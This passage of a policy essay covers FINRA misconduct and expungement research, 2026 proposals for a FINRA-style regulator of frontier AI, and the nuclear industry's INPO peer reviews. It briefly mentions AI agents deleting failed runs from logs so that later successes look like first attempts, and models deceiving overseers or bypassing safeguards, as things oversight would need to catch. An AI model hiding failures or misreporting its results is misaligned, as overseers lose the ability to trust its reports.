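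Seven percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. About a third of those with a record had offended more than once, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those were working in the industry again within a year, according to an earlier abstract of the study, *Economics Working Paper WP16115*. The firms that hired them tended to have worse misconduct records.

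Little had changed by 2024, when *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru) put the share of advisers with a history of serious misconduct at one in fifteen.

The study does not show that a government agency would have done better, because it has no comparison group under direct regulation. Some of the records are settled disputes in which the allegations were never proved. But the pattern seems inconsistent with strict screening by FINRA. Dismissing an adviser protects few customers if a rival firm hires the same person, and only a body with authority over all firms can prevent that. FINRA can bar people, and in 2025 it barred about 3 in every 10,000 brokers.

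### Deleting complaints

*Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) tests whether expungement worked as FINRA intended. The 6,660 requests it covers, from 2007 to 2016, suggest that brokers tried to remove about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms made. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

Brokers with a past expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. False complaints should predict little about a broker, so this suggests that the deleted complaints were not mostly false. But brokers who seek expungement probably attract more complaints anyway, because they have longer careers and are about twice as likely as others to deal with ordinary investors.

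Honigsberg and Jacob dealt with this by comparing brokers whose randomly generated lists of arbitrators differed in leniency. FINRA's software generates a list for each case, and the parties strike the arbitrators they like least. If brokers with lenient lists behave worse afterwards than those with strict ones, expungement itself is the likely cause. On this comparison, brokers who won expungement in borderline cases went on to have 0.31 more years with an allegation, or an expunged allegation, than those who lost. Further expungements seem to account for much of the difference. The winners were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firms.

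One explanation is that FINRA penalises repeat offenders more severely, and expungement resets the count of past offences. AI agents that could delete failed runs from their logs would gain a similar advantage, because each new success would look like a first attempt.

FINRA's *Response to Comments* (2022) lists guidance for arbitrators, a task force and minimum fees for requests as steps FINRA took to address the problem before its 2023 rule. The study's data end too early to show whether that rule has helped.

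### Madoff and Stanford

FINRA's most damaging failures came early. In December 2008 Bernard Madoff's investment business turned out to be a fraud, and about $65 billion in its customers' accounts existed only on paper. Two months later the SEC charged Allen Stanford over certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua, totaling about $7 billion. Both men had brokerages that belonged to FINRA, and Madoff had once sat on the NASD's board.

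FINRA's board set up a special committee led by Charles Bowsher, a former head of the Government Accountability Office. The committee reported in 2009 that FINRA had received credible warnings about Stanford's certificates from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. FINRA's staff did not pursue the warnings far enough, partly because they doubted that certificates from an offshore bank were securities and therefore under FINRA's authority. Madoff ran his fraud through an advisory business, which was outside FINRA's jurisdiction, but the committee concluded that examiners had come across facts that, with hindsight, they should have followed up.

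FINRA created an office for detecting fraud and asked Congress for authority over investment advisers, which Congress has not granted. The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about his business since 1992 and had never investigated them properly. The episode is therefore poor evidence for choosing one kind of regulator over the other. It better illustrates the problem of examiners checking only what is within their remit.

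### Whether the penalties are large enough

Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), which reports his criticism, also reports a complaint from SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises in securities lawsuits. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it applied the label to none, although SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved it.

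Enforcement has also been falling. FINRA filed about 23% fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, according to a law firm's analysis reported in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reports that one $26 million penalty against Robinhood Securities made up about a third of the year's fines.

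FINRA replies that formal cases are only part of its work. It resolves many investigations informally, and it has expanded a programme that lets firms fix problems before they become cases. Brian Rubin, a lawyer who tracks its penalties, also points to a strong stock market and a shrinking number of firms. These explanations may all be true, but both better compliance and weaker enforcement would reduce the number of cases, so the count alone is not enough to tell them apart.

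### Settled duties and new results

FINRA mostly punishes failures to do what a rule already required. Its largest fines in 2025 were for weak controls against money laundering, followed by improper communications, trade reporting and record-keeping, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. In a typical small case from FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions December 2025* (2025), the Boston firm Hoopoe Capital Markets paid $20,000 for failing to file the offering documents for five private investments, a violation that can be confirmed by checking whether the documents were filed.

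A similar body for AI could check much of a developer's conduct in the same way. For the safety filter, its examiners could check whether the developer had kept the full log and settled on its method before testing. Even if the developer had done both, the filter could still be unsafe if the 3,000 trial requests were easier than real attacks. To find that out, someone has to invent better attacks and run them.

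FINRA enforces some loosely defined duties, such as recommending investments that suit the customer, but its panels can compare each case with years of earlier ones. Reviewers of AI-generated research don't yet have a comparable set of past cases.

FINRA's arbitrators come closest to ruling on whether a claim is true when a broker asks them to expunge a customer's complaint from the broker's record, and they granted 84% of these requests. When a broker files the request separately from the customer's case, the opposing party is a brokerage firm, which has little reason to defend a complaint against one of its own brokers. A body that accepted AI-generated research on the developer's evidence alone would have the same weakness, unless it paid someone to argue that the result was wrong.

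## Proposals for a FINRA-style body for frontier AI

Four proposals for a supervised SRO for frontier AI appeared in the United States between April and July 2026. They concern vetting AI models, and none of the published texts deals with research that AI systems produce.

Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, published the first of these proposals in April. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, set out a personal plan on July 14 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a fourth plan inside the administration. Claims Journal also ran the story, as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Thomas published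 a much more detailed design at the end of July.

The government had just given developers a reason to want fixed rules. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI changed the release of another model at the government's request. Both companies called the government's actions excessive.

### The advocates' case

Thomas starts from the competitive pressure that weakens voluntary criteria and that led OpenAI to cut its testing time before release. If a statute made membership in a FINRA-style body compulsory, every frontier developer would have to follow the same rules, and none would lose customers by doing so.

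Another argument for a FINRA-style body is speed. A rule written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and Congress does not revise statutes at that pace. Under Thomas's plan, small changes such as a new benchmark would take effect at once, as some FINRA rules do, and larger changes would take months. A timeline of months looks optimistic for contested changes, given that FINRA's expungement rule took more than five years. But many of the updates an AI rule-setter would have to make would be to the tests themselves, and those could take effect at once.

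Thomas doubts that lawsuits or insurance could do the job instead. A company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters companies less than it should. Even as a pool, private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, also doubts that government could do the job alone. He writes in an abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of frontier models or judging the developers' safeguards.

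Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to submit the results of further tests before release. If those results were inadequate, the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the supervising agency could sue if the SRO did nothing.

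The idea won support from people who rarely agree. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's version and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk each called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation. They may have agreed easily because the early versions included so little about penalties.

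### The versions compared

| | Thomas, July | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations; foreign firms follow the rules but have no vote | Developers of frontier models, using 10²⁶ operations at first and a capability test later | Labs whose models reach benchmark scores that the body sets | Not reported |
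| Supervisor | A new agency in the Commerce Department, built from its AI testing centre | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal oversight, agency unnamed | SEC |
| Board | Elected industry governors, with two or three more independents | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
| Funding | Levy on providers of computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
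| What it checks | Models, including those for internal use, and developers' practices | First, whether developers follow their own frameworks; later, shared standards | Cyber and biological capabilities, deception, attempts to bypass safeguards | Unclear |
| On failure | Extra tests or monitoring; the agency can suspend a model or impose large fines | A chance to fix problems before the audit report is final; no stated penalty | Nothing at first; later, no release in the US | Not reported |

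Google's proposal would require the least at first. Auditors would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own published framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. Developers would also self-certify before each major release. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). Google expects audits against shared standards to follow once those standards exist.

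Hassabis would also begin with voluntary participation. Developers would share models with the body up to 30 days before release, and the arrangement would become compulsory once the testing had proved "effective and robust". Hassabis does not say who would decide that or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, similarly told Kahn's readers that the plan needs a precise roadmap from voluntary to mandatory participation. Hassabis goes further than the others in one way, by proposing that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

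The Bessent plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards, since banks worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Bloomberg's sources said the plan was still under deliberation, and Trump had not reviewed it.

Only Thomas explicitly proposes testing models that a developer keeps for internal use. This matters a lot for AI-generated safety work, because the agents that write the research run inside the company, possibly on a model it never releases.

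### How Thomas's design would work

Thomas changed several parts of the proposal between April and July. The April version would have turned the Frontier Model Forum into the SRO, given each member a board seat, collected fees from developers and created a new agency to supervise it. In the July version, members would elect the governors, because giving every firm a seat would make the board too large and let each firm push for rules that suit it.

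Membership would depend on a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training. A chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 7,900 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would take nine or ten months. According to Thomas, only a handful of models on the market exceed the threshold. Because the count measures the size of a training run and gives little direct information about what the model can do, the supervising agency would revise the threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test. The agency could also designate a company that had clearly structured its business to avoid membership.

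A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor, who would then need votes from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independents. On a board with five industry governors and seven independents, that means at least three industry votes and four independent votes. The agency could then veto the choice. If the whole board held an ordinary vote instead, the independents could seat anyone they liked, and industry might treat the newcomer as an enemy.

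The drawback is that three industry governors could keep a seat empty. Two vacancies among the independents would leave five governors on each side, and Thomas provides no tie-breaker. Letting independents stay on until their successors took office would remove most of the industry governors' reason to stall.

Thomas expects an SRO without outside pressure to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. Thomas's remedy combines two existing powers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the body that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a given subject, but it cannot impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules itself. The supervising agency for AI could request a rule by a statutory deadline and write its own if the SRO did not respond adequately. To stop the agency from taking over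 the drafting, Thomas would limit its edits to listed subjects, require public comment on its requests and let courts review disputes.

This power could matter a great deal for AI-generated research, on which the Frontier Model Forum has published no guidance. An agency could give the SRO six months to propose a rule on when a developer may cite AI-written research in a release decision. But the threat of an agency-written rule works only if the agency could write a tolerable one, and much of the argument for an SRO is that government cannot hire the people to do so. Even a crude rule might be enough of a threat, though, because developers would probably rather write their own than accept a flat ban on citing such research.

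Good staff would be expensive. Thomas uses $1 million a year as the benchmark for an AI engineer, so the Forum's entire 2025 revenue would pay for three. The SRO would instead be funded by a levy on compute providers, the companies that supply processing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum levy as a share of spending on compute. If that spending came to $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, enough to pay 100 engineers but no other expenses. Spreading the cost this widely makes it hard for any one developer to threaten the budget, though it would be easier for Google, which is both a large compute provider and a leading developer.

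Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who would form a standing committee across companies and could warn the SRO's board directly about new risks. The SRO could require officers to hold a licence to sign off on safety evaluations. An officer who signed carelessly could then presumably lose the licence, while one who resigned in protest could take it to another company. No officer could honestly vouch for all 1,601 methods in the ten-failure experiment, so an officer signing off on AI-generated work would have to certify the checking process and the sample that people had examined.

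Enforcement staff would be separate from the staff who design the tests. They would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release, and would try to settle disputes by getting problems fixed. Formal hearings would be rare, and the appeals process would resemble FINRA's.

### Choosing the supervising agency

The agency would review rules and appeals, approve the SRO's budget, set the membership threshold and examine the SRO. Thomas finds a drawback in every candidate for this role. The SEC knows more about supervising SROs than anyone else but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A new agency would have no inherited problems but could take years to set up. The Energy Department has no regulatory culture, and interagency committees have proved cumbersome.

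Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority over SROs. That seems too narrow, because Thomas points to supervised bodies in grid reliability, futures trading and horse racing. Congress can evidently give other agencies this authority too.

Thomas would build the new agency around the frontier-model testing done by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agency would stay within Commerce but be separate from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate. Thomas concedes that Commerce tends to favour industry. CAISI also had trouble keeping a director in 2026. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice because of past work for Anthropic, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

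CAISI still looks like a better choice than the SEC for judging AI-generated research. SEC staff could check that an SRO had followed its procedures, but a developer appealing a rejected experiment would want a reviewer who could understand the experiment.

### If the body judged AI-generated research

Testing a model begins when a developer wants to release it, but a rule about research would have to apply when a developer relies on a result, for instance by citing the safety filter's 3,000 clean trials as a reason for release. Such a rule would also let the SRO address tools made by non-members. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri, would fall outside the SRO because it trains no frontier models. The SRO could not discipline Meridian, but it could forbid its members to rely on a tool that failed the criterion.

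The timing of examinations would also change. Thirty days may be enough to test a finished model, but by then a developer's agents might have produced thousands of results, so examiners would do better to follow the research as it happens.

Auditors would need the research logs. To protect trade secrets, Google's proposal would limit them to predefined sets of documents, such as model cards, the summaries that developers publish with each model. A model card would not show that the agents had tried nineteen other filters first. A rival could indeed learn a good deal from complete logs about how a company trains its models. Thomas's design offers a way to give auditors the logs without showing them to competitors. Staff on loan from member companies would help draft the rules, but only the SRO's own employees would enforce them and need to see the logs.

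Google would also let a company respond to an auditor's findings, with a plan for corrections, before the report became final. That is reasonable when the finding is a missing document. When the finding concerns research, the final report would have to keep the original finding. Otherwise, a developer whose filter failed a check could patch the filter and end up with a record that looked like a first-time pass.

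Rerunning small experiments would take little compute. Training all 1,601 methods from the ten-failure experiment again, at half an hour each, would take about 800 machine-hours. Larger results are harder to check. To verify the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, an examiner would have to work inside Anthropic or watch its staff repeat it. Under Hassabis's plan, the body would eventually build its own held-out tests, which developers could not see in advance. Its examiners could then test the filter on 3,000 requests that the agents had never had a chance to study.

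The SRO's largest expense would be examiners able to assess an experiment's method. Each would cost $1 million a year, so the SRO could afford to have them read only a sample. It would also need such people for appeals. Thomas wants governors with judgement and political skill, and does not require eminent scientists. Such a board could decide whether a company had hidden a log, but it would need a technical panel to advise it on whether 3,000 trials were independent.

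The SRO could strike a failed result from the developer's safety case, and the developer could still go ahead with the release if the remaining evidence was strong enough.

### Constitutional objections

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give a private body power over others unless public officials keep the final say. To satisfy the doctrine, Thomas proposes that the agency approve every rule, hear appeals and have its own enforcement power. Some courts have suggested that the agency must also be able to edit the rules, which is one reason Thomas includes that power. According to the Cato Institute, companies and others have raised similar objections to the private authority that regulates horse racing.

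In *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy writes that FINRA changed its rules on expelling members after the 2024 appeal ruling in the Alpine Securities case, and that a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026. Hoefer concludes that a private body can test models and recommend action, but the government must review serious penalties before they take effect.

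The remaining question is whether a developer may release a model while its appeal awaits review. Allowing release could expose the public to a dangerous model for months, but forbidding it would let a private body keep a product off the market on its own authority, which is close to what the appeals court objected to. The Cato essay suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for review and decide in advance whether a company may release a model under temporary safeguards during an appeal. John Saad's case took fourteen years, and a frontier model may be obsolete in one, so the deadlines would have to be short.

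The power to judge research might be easier to defend in court than the power to ban releases, because telling a developer that it may not cite one experiment is a milder restriction. The Cato essay also accepts that private bodies are well suited to setting standards, testing and auditing. But if a release depended entirely on that experiment, disallowing it would have the same effect as a ban, and a court would probably recognize this.

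According to Thomas, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore relies on the SRO's board for independence. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative public-interest law firm, sees that independence as the defect. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that people who enforce federal law exercise executive power, so they must be appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause prescribes and answer to the president. FINRA's officials meet neither requirement. The foundation has made this argument in a pending case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

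The usual reply is that FINRA only assists the SEC, whose commissioners the president appoints. How well this reply applies to an AI body depends on how much its supervising agency controls. A strong agency would better answer Morgan's objection but leave the body with less of the independence that Thomas wants. A court that fully accepted Morgan's objection would also have to strike down much of FINRA's authority. Judges may hesitate to go that far, but if they did, their ruling would also invalidate an AI body with the same design.

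### Capture and the entry threshold

Whoever sets the membership threshold decides which companies bear the costs and which vote on the rules. Established developers might set it low to burden smaller rivals, or define "frontier" so that their own less prominent models are exempt. In April Thomas thought the danger modest, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. By July the essay acknowledged that incumbents would want to draw the boundary to their advantage, and gave the decision to the agency. Hassabis would leave it to the body itself, a weaker arrangement, although a board with enough independent members might compensate.

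Critics worry about capture more generally because the membership would be so small. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more influence than a typical brokerage, but replies that a dozen companies are also easier to watch. Bernard Madoff could hide among thousands of brokerages, whereas every frontier developer already attracts close attention. This argument is stronger for model releases, which are public, than for internal research, which outsiders cannot see. Hoefer would have the body expire after five years unless Congress voted to keep it.

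Developers can also shape a rule-setter by defining what it covers. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes this complaint about the FARO. Google would have the body define frontier capabilities by whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That definition would not cover a flawed experiment that made a deceptive model look honest.

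The Cato essay objects to copying FINRA at all. It argues that a private body with power over companies' livelihoods needs close supervision, which brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. It also expects an AI version to come under growing federal control, as securities self-regulation did. The essay proposes several specialised bodies instead. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. The bodies could impose penalties only if an agency promptly reviewed them before they took effect. Otherwise, only government could impose penalties.

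This would be an improvement for some safety work. A body of biologists would be well placed to judge whether the filter's trial requests resembled real attempts to make a pathogen. But research on whether a model deceives its overseers does not clearly belong to any existing agency, and a tool such as Petri produces evidence on several risks at once. The essay also warns that companies might seek out the most lenient body. Thomas's experience of cumbersome multi-agency committees is another reason for doubt, though the Cato plan would give each agency its own body and require less joint work.

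### Where the idea stands

Hassabis wanted the body to be running "before year-end" and said other leading developers agreed with the general direction, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and the administration could soon converge on a FINRA-style regulator.

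The proposals came fairly close to adoption. In August officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for companies that make state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft had stalled by the end of the month, as Hess (2026) also reported in *US still pinning down AI approach*. An order would only partly have substituted for a statute. Thomas thinks the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary body and make federal contracts conditional on its standards, but only Congress could make membership compulsory and the rules binding.

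Neither Congress nor the developers were united behind a FINRA-style body. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 23 that would require independent audits and incident reports. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus in mid-September and that the president still opposed regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release.

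On September 29, Trump previewed a pact under which AI companies would police themselves. The text was still unreleased, and Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted that the pact raised questions about enforcement. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning would have no federal supervisor.

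## Peer review among operators: the nuclear industry's INPO

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private nonprofit whose 22 members include every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States. It works mostly by sending experienced operators to watch how their peers at other plants run reactors. It can't fine anyone, and no statute requires a company to join. Nobody has yet tried its method on AI models or AI-generated research, so any lesson for either rests on analogy.

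### From Three Mile Island to INPO

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, draining cooling water from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same failure had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but a shift supervisor worked out what was happening in time to prevent damage. According to Devanney, a blogger on nuclear policy, nobody told the rest of the industry, so the operators in Pennsylvania didn't know that closing one valve would have ended the emergency.

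President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, Dartmouth College's president. That October, it concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made it worse. The commissioners blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. They also criticised the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for treating compliance with its rules as equivalent to safety, and told the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded INPO before the end of the year.

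The NRC still licenses plants and inspects them for compliance with federal rules. INPO compares the plants with the best practice it can find, which often goes beyond those rules. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, describing INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

INPO has an operating budget of about $110 million, nearly all from members' dues, according to its own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. That is more than $1 million a year for each American reactor, and about 37 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. INPO has about 375 staff, some of them on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Its governance looks much more like the Forum's. The board consists of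 INPO's own chief executive and chief executives from member companies, and a council of 10 to 15 outsiders can only advise.

### How an evaluation works

A plant receives a visit about every two years. Full peer reviews, which follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, alternate with lighter site visits. Before the team arrives, INPO analyses the plant's data and sends observers when the workload is heaviest, such as during a refuelling shutdown.

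A full review takes 18 to 25 people. A lighter visit can take as few as four, and INPO sends more people to plants that are doing badly. The borrowed peers work at other companies' plants, so they can notice what a career inspector might miss, such as a crew following a procedure in a way everybody on site has stopped questioning.

The team spends much of its time observing work, including maintenance, radiation protection, chemistry, fire drills and, where possible, a start-up or shutdown. It also puts control-room crews through simulated emergencies. The evaluators compare what they see with INPO's performance objectives and criteria, which cover 15 areas and which INPO wrote with its members.

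Evaluators write up each shortcoming as a finding with a recommendation. The papers that the president of Philadelphia Electric sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988) include a finding from the company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1985, evaluators found that managers there did too little day-to-day monitoring and coaching. The evaluators linked this to weaknesses in operations, maintenance and housekeeping, noted a related finding from the year before, and recommended that managers spend more time observing the work.

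INPO then gives the plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. The team presents its results to the utility's chief executive in person at an exit meeting. The team often adds comments too subjective for the report, so that the company can act on a suspected problem before it becomes measurable.

The detailed report stays private, but a chief executive can't hide a poor rating from the other chief executives. Claims Journal reported in 2010 that they met several times a year, had to attend the session on plant evaluations, and, if their plants were weak, had to explain to the rest what had gone wrong and what they would do about it. Michael Morris, whose company owned two reactors and dozens of other power plants, said he always knew how the reactors were doing but was less sure about two of the coal units.

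A bad rating also costs money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities own jointly, receives the evaluation reports and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. NEIL sells policies only to INPO members, so membership is formally voluntary but close to mandatory in practice for a utility that operates a nuclear plant.

INPO later checks whether the plant has fixed the problems the team found. At Peach Bottom, a small group returned four months after the 1985 evaluation. Since 2014, INPO has also monitored every plant continuously, with one person following about six stations. INPO places plants in serious decline in its Special Focus category, and they must carry out a recovery plan. If a company won't cooperate, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the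 company's membership.

Between visits, INPO shares lessons of the kind that never reached Three Mile Island. Members send it a first record of the most urgent events within six business days. When an event or trend matters to all members, INPO can issue a report whose recommendations they must follow, and its evaluators check compliance on site. It issued one in 2019 after debris damaged fuel at several plants. INPO can therefore respond to a failure at one company by setting a standard that binds all members, without a public comment period.

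In a separate procedure for training, INPO's evaluators examine a plant's programmes, but the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which is independent of the utilities, decides whether to accredit them. The board can put a programme on probation or withdraw accreditation, and reconsiders each one every six years. Former NRC executives take part in its work, and the NRC may observe its sessions. The NRC accepts accreditation as a way of meeting the federal training rule. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority here.

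### The shared-fate argument

Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, gave the best-known explanation of INPO's influence in his mid-1990s book *Hostages of Each Other*. The public doesn't distinguish between nuclear operators, so an accident at the worst plant brings protests, new rules and cancelled orders for all of them. Every chief executive therefore has a selfish reason to care how the worst plant is run. INPO's ratings show them which plant that is, and the meetings give them a chance to do something about it. Most of them have known one another for years and don't want to run the plant that endangers the rest.

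The Fukushima accident in 2011 supports the premise of shared fate. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that nearly all of Japan's reactors stood idle for several years afterward, including those of companies that had no part in the accident. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act also ties operators together financially. Reddy explains in a blog post on insurance that every reactor operator must contribute if the damages from any operator's accident exceed the private insurance. Congress thus created part of this shared fate, and it could create a similar tie in another industry.

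Shared fate can also give companies a reason to hide things. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out in court. Trout recounts that other plant owners wanted the publicity to stop and pressured the two sides into an abrupt settlement. That pressure protected the industry's reputation but did not make any reactor safer.

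Rees did not think peer pressure worked on its own. Trout draws on Rees's research to argue that the NRC's power to revoke a licence still matters when a company ignores its peers. The Peach Bottom case is the clearest test of how peer pressure and regulatory pressure combine.

### Peach Bottom

On March 24, 1987, the NRC learned that control-room operators at Peach Bottom had been sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down its one running reactor within 36 hours. By then it had established that staff on various shifts, especially the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift, had at times slept or neglected their duties over a period of at least five months. In a notice to other plants, the NRC (1987) added that shift supervisors and plant managers had either condoned this or should have known about it.

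The shutdown came 27 months after INPO's first serious warning. INPO's president, Zack Pate, reconstructed the history in a confidential letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board in January 1988:

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and warns the two top executives | |
| December 1985 | Rates the plant 5 and calls its standards unacceptably low | |
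| April 1986 | Returns for a progress check; Pate meets the executives privately about a control-rod error | |
| June 1986 | | Criticises management's defensiveness and asks the chief executive to come to Washington |
| Autumn 1986 | Raises the rating to 4 | The chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Orders the shutdown |
| August and September 1987 | Tells the board committee that the company's planned changes won't last; returns the rating to 5 | Rejects the company's claim that the trouble was confined to the plant |
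| January 1988 | Asks the company to give Pate's letter to the NRC, the insurer and the plant's co-owners | |

For more than two years, neither INPO's ratings nor the NRC's private warnings changed much, and fines didn't either. The Government Accountability Office's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed* reports eight notices of violation against Peach Bottom between 1970 and 1987 and $485,000 in penalties. Jeff Place, an INPO vice president, says recovering from a simple emergency shutdown now costs a plant about $10 million.

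The problem became impossible to ignore only with the shutdown order, and even then the executives resisted INPO's diagnosis. Pate wrote that when evaluators presented new findings in October 1987, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised. In December the chief operating officer at first refused to let INPO see the company's internal investigation. When INPO got access, it read accounts of paper-ball fights in the control room and of one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

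After the shutdown, INPO kept the blame from stopping at the operators. Pate warned the board committee that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC and still leave head office unchanged. Both top executives left within months of the letter, and the plant did not restart until 1989. Trout, citing Rees, says INPO engineered the removal of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the NRC. This seems to be the same case, and if so, "leaking" is the wrong word. Pate asked the company to hand over the letter, and Austin, the chief operating officer, sent it with a covering note that accepted full responsibility and claimed that the letter raised no new issues of substance.

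INPO's evaluators saw low standards and poor supervision during their visits, but they didn't catch anyone asleep. Six General Electric engineers, whom the utility had hired to sit with the shifts and improve their professionalism, did find people sleeping and told management. When that had no effect, they went to the NRC.

Peer pressure has sometimes been enough to make operators act on safety problems. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular problems.

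### The safety record and its rival explanations

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in 1980 and more than 90% of the time by 2010. The median capability factor, a slightly different measure that excludes lost output managers could not have prevented, was above 93% at the end of 2024. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, but by 2010 a typical reactor had no automatic shutdowns in a year. INPO also reports that radiation doses to workers and industrial accidents are close to their record lows. No American plant has had an accident like Three Mile Island since 1979.

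It is hard to establish how much of this is due to INPO, because every operator joined and there are no non-members to compare. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. That result depends on an assumption about what would have happened without INPO, and several other things changed in the same decades.

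Federal regulation is the most obvious alternative explanation for the plants' improvement. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its requirements for training, control rooms and emergency procedures and stationed inspectors at every plant. These changes began at almost the same time as INPO, so their effects can't be separated by date. Devanney thinks INPO is a much better regulator than the NRC, but he attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to growing demand for electricity in a country that had built too many power stations. Average output was still only about 66% of capacity in 1990, after a decade of INPO visits, and the largest gains came in the 1990s.

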